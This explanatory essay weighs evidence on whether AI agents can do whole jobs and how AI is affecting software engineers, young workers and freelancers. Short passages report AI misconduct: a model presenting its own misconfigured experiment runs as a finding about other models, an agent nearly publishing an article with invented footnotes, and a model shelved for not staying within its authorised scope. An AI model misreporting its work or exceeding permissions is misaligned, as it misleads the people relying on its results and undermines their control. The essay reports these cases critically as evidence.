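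Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't solve the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, test scores rose substantially, but the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly rose. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

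METR doesn't claim that AI can't pass a review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of unusable code may be much lower now. But the changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

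Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects are sometimes too strict because their writers only wanted to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. But when METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

Feedback doesn't always fix the work either. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about survey results he supplied. He gave the model about forty comments over two rounds. It added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

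### Eleven tasks from one office

Epoch AI has since expanded Ho's experiment into a larger test of whether AI can do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

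*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a simple one. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models, a mistake that could make a report wrong on its main question even if the code and arithmetic were correct.

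The criteria that AI already meets may be the easy ones, which is one reason why 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Hong and colleagues had also removed the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have risen from 65% to about 68%. But the share of tasks Epoch AI could hand over would have gone from none to one in twelve.

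Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer ones. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The test is harder than a job because the AI doesn't get the comments on a first draft that a new employee would, but easier because somebody had already chosen the tasks. It also covers only one research organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff wrote the criteria. Other work, such as an insurer's routine claims, might suit AI better than Epoch AI's research does.

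Most other tests of office work are less like a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. In all three, the AI gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results, without asking what the client wants or considering the company's policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham expect that an AI with very high scores on these tests would change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

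In February, Ho forecast dates that were far apart for AI that can code and AI that can do a whole job.

| Part of Ho's job | Even chance that AI can do it |
| --- | --- |
| Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model | Late 2027 |
| Publishing a finished article on two websites | Mid-2028 |
| Writing an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
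| The whole job | Several years after that |

Ho expects AI to do the software task first, although he finds it much harder than writing the article. He expects to keep his job after AI can do all three tasks because the work will shift to whatever AI still does badly. For example, if AI learned to write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people who say a job "is just" some task, and then forecast when AI will do that task, will usually pick too early a date. These are one person's guesses about his own job, and he says he holds the view loosely. Still, people often don't know the next obstacle in a job until they reach it, so a list of tasks written beforehand will tend to leave it out.

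### Six days on a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much vaguer work and much more time. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to tell when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for experiments, and a computer with full web access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

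The agents did nearly all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and collected reviews of their drafts by email. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were still bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

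Most of what went wrong had little to do with coding. The agent working on personas planned to explore three methods over 42 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction again, and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. A subagent that reviewed the drafts didn't recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and claiming less. Both papers also ran over the conference's page limit, so the organisers would have rejected them unread.

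On Friday the engineer argued for abandoning her own tool because she had noticed that it wasn't worth improving. These agents made that kind of decision badly.

The AI reviews identified many of the faults the human experts found, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether such reviews are reliable enough to train models on. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

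Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so the experiment has no equivalent of METR's 68%. Conference reviews are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which suggested that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. That inconsistency would matter a lot for a borderline paper, but these two scored 1 and 2 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

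Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions and how much comes from improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving known scores, systems that work on well-defined tasks, like OpenAI's research intern, could greatly speed up research without being able to choose a good research question, but they would be assisting researchers rather than replacing them.

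### An editor and a new business

There are few accounts of AI doing an actual job. In one, Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, a reporter at the technology newsletter tried to replace its editor, Casey Newton, with an agent based on Claude Fable 5. The agent had nearly six years of the newsletter's posts, every edit Newton had made to the reporter's articles and almost a year of the team's private chats, which is more background than most human editors get when they start.

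Newton accepted the agent's first pitch for a column, but the agent broke down partway through writing it. With some help, it wrote a column the reporter considered pretty good. It made about one factual error in every two columns, which the reporter thought wasn't much worse than a person would do.

The agent's editing was much weaker. The reporter estimated that about 95% of Newton's comments were helpful, compared with about 30% of the agent's. The agent was so fast that the reporter still found it worthwhile to sort through its comments for the useful ones.

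Newton also reminds people to finish their work. The reporter had tried using Claude for this, but it didn't help because the reporter didn't care what a language model thought. Better writing from the model wouldn't change that. The experiment has ended and Newton still has his job, although the reporter plans to use AI for some of the editing Newton used to do. This is a single case, and the judge was an employee who likes working with the boss, so the percentages are only impressions.

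Running a business is in some ways a better test, because nobody chooses the tasks and the bank balance provides a score. Cotra pointed out in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't even run a vending machine at a profit. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has at least made an impressive start on a business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the blog's author told it to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month.

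The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issue. It also wrote a marketing plan and a price list. The author calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI by tasks on a computer and says this definition excludes most actual jobs.

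Launching a business is a bounded task. The model handed in a plan and a first issue that a reader could judge the same day. Running the business would mean finding subscribers, responding when a salesman complains that last month's issue sent him to the wrong town, and noticing when a city changes its website. The $20,000 would be good but not conclusive evidence that the model could do this, because a good idea can make money under poor management and many competent people start businesses that fail.

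### Twenty tasks in a row

A worker who usually succeeds at individual tasks can still fail often over a week. If the chance of success on each task is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is p^n. For 20 tasks, that is about 1% if the success rate per task is 80%, and about 82% if it is 99%.

| Success rate on each task | No failures in 20 tasks (a week) | No failures in 80 tasks (a month) |
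| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% |

Raising the worker's success rate from 80% to 95% would eliminate three-quarters of its failures, but it would still fail at least one task in almost every month. To have a 50% chance of a month without failures, it would need to succeed on about 99.1% of tasks.

Real failures aren't independent, and this can greatly affect how useful an AI is. Suppose three AI accountants each have 20 tasks a week and succeed on 80% of them overall. The first fails at random, so it completes about one week in a hundred without a failure. The second fails on the same four tasks every week. It never has a perfect week, but its employer can give those four tasks to a person and leave the other 16 to the AI. The third does everything right for four weeks, then misreads a new company policy and gets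 the whole fifth week wrong. Four-fifths of its weeks are perfect, but the employer has to find out which weeks those are.

These accountants all have the same success rate, but the second is the easiest to employ. The third might be the most dangerous, since four good weeks would encourage people to stop checking.

Many errors also do no harm because someone corrects them in time. If a worker or a colleague catches and repairs a share r of the failures, the success rate that matters becomes

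1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

With p at 80% and r at 90%, this is 98%, and the chance of a week without a lasting failure rises from 1% to 67%. An agent that is good at checking its work could therefore be employable with a fairly mediocre first-attempt success rate. One of the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested found a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main result. But both agents received accurate criticism of their research design many times and didn't fix the problems, and an error that someone notices but doesn't repair counts as a failure.

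The strategy video game Slay the Spire gives some idea of how much room for error matters. According to Mantell and Stewart, Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. Each run takes a long series of choices, and Astra probably gets some of them wrong and still wins. At the hardest difficulty, which presumably forgives fewer mistakes, it wins only 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

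Jobs vary in the same way. A bad first draft takes an editor a few minutes to fix. But when Astra set the token budget too low, that one early mistake ruined the conclusion and more than a fifth of the runs. Other mistakes can't be undone. Ho was testing whether an agent could prepare an article for publication when he saw its cursor hover over the button that would have sent the article, which contained invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't press the button, and Ho stepped in.

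Employers also have to trust a worker with access to accounts, files and customers, and even a very capable AI system may exceed its permissions. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

### How to tell whether AI has held a job

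No published test comes close to showing that an AI has held an ordinary remote job for months, but the insurer's comparison between an AI and a new claims handler could be adapted to test this. Suppose a company with two vacancies for accountants fills one with an AI and the other with a person, and nobody writes a list of tasks for either.

In six months the company would close its accounts six times and hear from its auditors at least once, so some of the slow errors would show up. The trial would also show whether the AI improves with experience. Epoch AI found little sign of this when it first had models play a board game repeatedly, although frontier models since GPT-6 Astra have averaged better than the median human player.

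Colleagues would have to record how much time they spent explaining things to each worker, correcting mistakes and quietly doing parts of the job themselves. If they spent 15 hours a week on the AI and three on the person, those 12 extra hours would mean the AI had saved the company at most 28 hours of a 40-hour job, however good the finished accounts looked. At the end, outside accountants would examine both sets of books without knowing which worker had produced them, and the manager would decide whether to keep each worker at its actual cost.

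The company should also leave the job as it was. If it gives the unusual contracts to someone else and lets the AI handle the rest, it has divided the job between an AI and a person, though that may be a sensible decision. The same is true if the manager writes the AI a detailed plan each morning.

Comparing the AI with a human hire matters because people fail too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Without the comparison, an AI would be held to a standard that no employee meets.

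One successful trial would show that AI can hold a job, but not how reliably. Even if AI succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The jobs would also have to vary, because success in 20 accounting jobs would be weak evidence that AI could work as a recruiter.

An AI could fail this trial in the engineer's job and still count as an Automated Coder, because the remaining researchers and managers could choose its tasks and catch its mistakes. The accountant's employer would be hiring the AI partly so that nobody else had to do those things.

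## What has happened to software engineers and other remote workers so far

Programmers at several technology companies now write only a small part of their code themselves. Programming is therefore the first large occupation where we can see what happens to workers after AI takes over the task they are best known for.

### Who writes the code

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google later reported 50%, and then 75%. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

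These shares measure where the code's text came from, not how many hours people spent on it or who decided what it should do. A company could reach these shares, or the 90% Amodei predicted, and need either fewer programmers or more.

Companies may also count AI-written code differently. A company could credit AI with a line that an engineer started and autocomplete finished. Google and Anthropic both sell coding tools, and outsiders can't check either company's figure.

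### Whether AI makes developers faster

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

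Random assignment is the best way to establish cause, because the harder tasks would all end up in one group only by bad luck. But the result applies to 16 people who knew their code thoroughly and used tools that are now long out of date.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. The design also had a serious problem by then, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks from the random assignment to avoid doing them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit.

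*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that other experiments had found developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. It also cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The study is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because an engineer with a lot to finish might use AI more that week and would have produced more anyway.

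### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

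It reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, which works out to about 40 a month per developer written with AI and four or five without it.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests. The gain was small at first and grew with use.

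The comparison shows AI's effect only if the output of developers who took up AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Their output was flat before they started, which is reassuring. But if some developers began using AI in the same month they decided to work harder, the comparison would overstate AI's effect. Two stricter methods, which compare people only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, though the higher estimate wasn't statistically significant. He and his colleagues think these estimates are too low, because both methods treat the company's surge in output in early 2026 as a company-wide change unrelated to AI.

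Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The AI fees for the extra output were low compared with what engineers are paid. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. If AI accounts for all 23 extra pull requests, each cost about $37 in fees, not counting the time people spent on them.

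Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the code's age may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a bank or insurer with 20-year-old software is unlikely to double its software output soon.

### Who checks the code

The most striking change at the company was in code review, a part of the job that people are supposed to keep. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

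| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People had stopped reviewing nearly a third of the changes, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can take over reviewing code as well as writing it. But the reversal rate is a crude measure of quality, because it doesn't count undiscovered security holes or working code that will be hard to change later.

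AI-generated code may need more checking when people do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. So the company in He and colleagues' study may have saved time partly by skipping reviews that had become slower.

The company doesn't seem to have responded by having fewer people write code. If total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer grew 2.09-fold, about 50% more people must have been submitting them. Some may have been managers, whose output rose by about 86% when they started using AI, so the company didn't necessarily hire that many engineers. But if it had used AI mainly to get rid of programmers, the number of people submitting pull requests would have fallen.

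### From more code to more software

More pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software, or more of it. In a study that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases (versions published for others to use) by only 30%. Downloads didn't increase to match.

| Stage | Measure | Level compared with before AI |
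| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times |
| Proposing changes | Pull requests per developer at one company | 2.09 times, of which AI explains about 1.46 |
| Publishing software | Releases | 1.3 times |
| Using software | Downloads | No matching increase |

The rows come from two studies of different developers, so the exact differences between them don't mean much. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured both coding activity and releases, and at the top of their range, each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

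This looks like the result of weak links, probably in deciding what to build, testing it with customers and publishing it. Other explanations are more favorable to AI. Each release may contain more, as pull requests did at He and colleagues' company, and people may be writing programs for themselves that they never publish. Downloads also depend on how much time users have to try new software, which AI hasn't increased. Still, the 180% was a very poor measure of how much more software the world was getting.

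### What replacement would look like

Output per developer would rise whether AI was replacing developers or assisting them, so the rise doesn't show which is happening. If each developer produces 1.46 times as much, a company with 100 developers might need only 68 or still need all 100, depending on how much more software its customers want. The gain for the whole job is probably smaller than the gain in pull requests, because an engineer's other tasks limit it.

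OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that an occupation may survive because institutions need a person to hold accountable. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this being true, but the point is reasonable.

To tell replacement from assistance, you have to look at people's jobs and pay as well.

| Measure | If AI replaces developers | If AI assists them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per developer | Rises | Rises |
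| Number of developers while output grows | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Developers' pay | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Human time spent on each piece of AI work | Falls towards zero | Remains substantial |
| Hiring after someone leaves | Company leaves the post empty | Company fills it, perhaps with different duties |

Signs of whether AI is assisting or replacing engineers can be mixed. If a company kept all its engineers but stopped hiring new ones, AI would look like assistance to its employees but like replacement to applicants.

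### The gap for young workers

In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study of payroll data, known as "Canaries". They found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment.

The 19% gap compares employment among these young workers with employment among their peers, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers grew by 10%, the same gap would mean that theirs fell by about 11%. The original study, in August 2025, found that employment among young software developers had actually fallen, to nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. It put the overall gap at 13%, after allowing for anything that had affected a whole company at once. So a bad year at a technology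 firm can't explain the result by itself, but something that affected beginners in computer jobs at many firms could.

Remote work is one possible explanation, other than AI, for weaker hiring of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Most of these jobs can be done from home, and many companies let their staff do so after the pandemic. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near someone who knows the job. If that is harder to arrange online, employers with remote teams might prefer experienced people, whom they can also recruit from anywhere.

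The growth of the gap from 13% to 19% in a year doesn't rule this out, even though remote work hardly changed in that year while AI improved a great deal. A single lasting drop in hiring could produce nearly the same growth. Suppose everyone enters these jobs at 22, and employers began hiring 20% fewer beginners at the end of 2022. The drop would take four years to affect everyone aged 22 to 25, because the older members of the group would have been hired before it. The gap would be about 13% in the summer of 2025 and 18% in the summer of 2026, and would then level off at 20%.

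If the gap keeps growing well past 20% over the next year or two, it would need a cause that is also growing, and AI would be the obvious one. Comparing beginners whose employers brought everyone back to the office with beginners on remote teams would also help. If the gap were as large in the office, remote work would be a poor explanation.

The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, according to a working paper described in the Russian news report *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026). The paper uses American unemployment insurance records and online career histories. Graduates had also become less likely to enter these occupations, starting with the class of 2021. General economic changes were already hurting technology jobs, so a comparison of employment before and after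 ChatGPT will overstate the harm done by AI.

The same paper found that after ChatGPT came out, graduates whose courses had covered more of the work that AI can do found their first jobs faster and earned more in them. This association may not be causal, because those graduates may have been stronger candidates anyway. Still, it is some evidence against the claim that AI has already made such skills worthless.

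### Posts that companies don't fill

Payroll data show how many people have jobs but not why an employer didn't hire someone. Three economists at Anthropic, Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, asked employers directly. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports on their 66 interviews at 58 American companies, which ranged from dental practices to investment funds.

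Only two of the companies had eliminated a role entirely because of automation and let someone go as a result. Two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, mostly by not creating posts they would otherwise have needed to grow. Ten had hired people because of AI, mainly to introduce and support it. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that they would have needed, on average, four times as many employees without it.

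Companies can shrink a good deal without layoffs by replacing only some of the people who leave. If a tenth of a company's engineers leave each year and it replaces only half of them, it will have about 19% fewer engineers after four years. The effect would fall almost entirely on people looking for work.

All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the economists didn't choose them at random, so the interviews are good evidence of how AI can reduce hiring but poor evidence of how often it does. Managers may also misjudge how many people they would have hired without AI. The estimate of "four times as many" came from the founder of an AI start-up, who may have overestimated because a high number is flattering.

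A survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests a milder effect. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* reports that 11% of companies using AI had cut staff in the previous year, compared with 12% of those not using it, and that 39% of the companies using AI had added staff. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company has more money to spend on new tools, and its growth can hide the posts it decided not to fill. Nearly half of the companies that cut staff because of automation thought young employees had suffered more than experienced ones.

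White-collar employment as a whole has changed little while output has grown. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) cites an analysis of finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Employment in these industries has fallen by about 2% since its peak in late 2022, while their output has grown by about 16% after inflation.

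Output per worker has therefore risen by about 18%. At the American economy's usual 1.9% a year, it would have risen by 7% or 8% over the same period. AI might explain some of the difference, but so might a recovery from the heavy hiring of 2021 and 2022, which left some companies with more staff than they needed. The industries also employ many people who aren't programmers, so a loss of software jobs could be hard to see in the total.

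Some of the new vacancies are for forward-deployed engineers, who work with a client to find out what it needs and fit AI into its operations. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that advertisements for these engineers on the job site Indeed were 5,230% higher in April 2026 than in January 2025. There were very few to begin with, so the percentage is a poor guide to the number of jobs. The increase fits the assistance pattern, in which engineers spend less time writing code and more time finding out what the code should do. Qubit reports a similar change at the companies that had gained the most from AI, where developers had begun to help design products and talk to customers.

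### Freelancers lose work first

Freelance work should show the effects of AI early, because a client who needs fewer freelancers can stop posting projects, while a company that needs fewer employees may wait for people to leave. Nine of the companies that Anthropic's economists interviewed had cut their contractors, including developers, customer service agents and lawyers. One financial company dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. The company could already describe this work precisely enough to hand it to a stranger, which also makes it suitable for an AI agent.

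On November 10, 2026, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published a joint study, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*. They found that demand was shifting between services, that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that projects involving AI were larger. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | AI-related projects compared with others |
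| --- | --- |
| Budget for fixed-price projects | About 52% higher |
| Advertised hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days, on hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The comparison allows for the type of work and the month of the posting. The bigger budgets for AI skills mostly paid for more hours rather than much higher hourly rates. The figures come from different sets of contracts, so they don't show what any one freelancer earned.

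The figures may be accurate, but OpenAI and Upwork would both like readers to conclude that AI brings freelancers bigger and better projects. OpenAI sells systems that can do some of the freelancers' work, and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring people. The two companies also do business together, and OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* describes Upwork as an "OpenAI shop".

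The more basic problem is that the comparison can't include projects that clients now give to a chatbot instead of posting. Losing small projects this way can even make a market look healthier. Suppose clients post five projects at $100 and five at $500, for an average price of $300. If four of the small ones disappear, the average rises to $433 while total spending falls from $3,000 to $2,600.

Something like this may be happening on Upwork. In its third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported $914 million of services sold through its platform and said the platform was moving toward larger clients and more complex work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged earlier in the year that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less.

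The Chinese article also uses counts by outside firms. In 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. These counts reached Huxiu through a blog, so I wouldn't rely on the decimals. But if they are roughly right, most of the decline was in work above entry level. Entry-level projects made up less than 9% of the total in 2025, so all other postings must have fallen by about 18%.

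Counts of postings can't show why postings fell, since clients may have moved to other sites or had less money to spend. Differences between kinds of work are more informative, because a weak economy wouldn't obviously hurt writers more than animators. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* describes nearly 125,000 contracts on Useme, a Polish platform, in the year to September 2026. Copywriting contracts fell by 12% and translation by 14%, while graphic design grew by 4% and video production by more than two-thirds. The median value of a copywriting contract rose by 22%, as would happen if clients had stopped paying people for the simplest texts.

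Video is an exception, even though AI speeds up editing too. Cheaper editing seems to have led clients to order much more of it, as cheaper code might lead companies to order more software. Demand for translation work fell, perhaps because a client who has one good translation of a document doesn't need another.

Experienced freelancers may be losing some of their advantage too. The UCLA Anderson Review summarises research on nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from the start of 2021 to early 2026, which suggests that clients now see workers of different skill levels as more interchangeable. If a beginner with AI can produce nearly what an expert can, clients have less reason to pay for the expert. This would affect pay before it affected the number of people working. The finding seems to conflict with the Canaries result, in which beginners do worse. One possible explanation is that employers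 hire beginners partly to train them, while freelance clients only want the finished work.

### How many companies use AI

Unemployment in the United States was 4.1% in November 2026, half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, uses this to argue that predictions of a jobs apocalypse have been greatly exaggerated. That is hard to dispute as a description of the labour market so far, but the unemployment rate is weak evidence about what AI can do, because most companies don't use AI yet.

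The share of US companies using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census surveys that asked the same question throughout. Large companies are more likely to use it, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher. Some employees also use it without telling anyone. One manager complained to Anthropic's economists that staff were using the ten hours a week that AI saved them to walk their dogs, which wouldn't show up in payroll data.

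Using AI can also mean anything from a few chatbot subscriptions to a department run by agents. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

Neither survey can show whether AI caused anyone to lose a job, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The lack of movement in profits is still informative, because an insurer that had replaced its claims department with agents would save most of the department's wages, which is enough for its finance director to notice.
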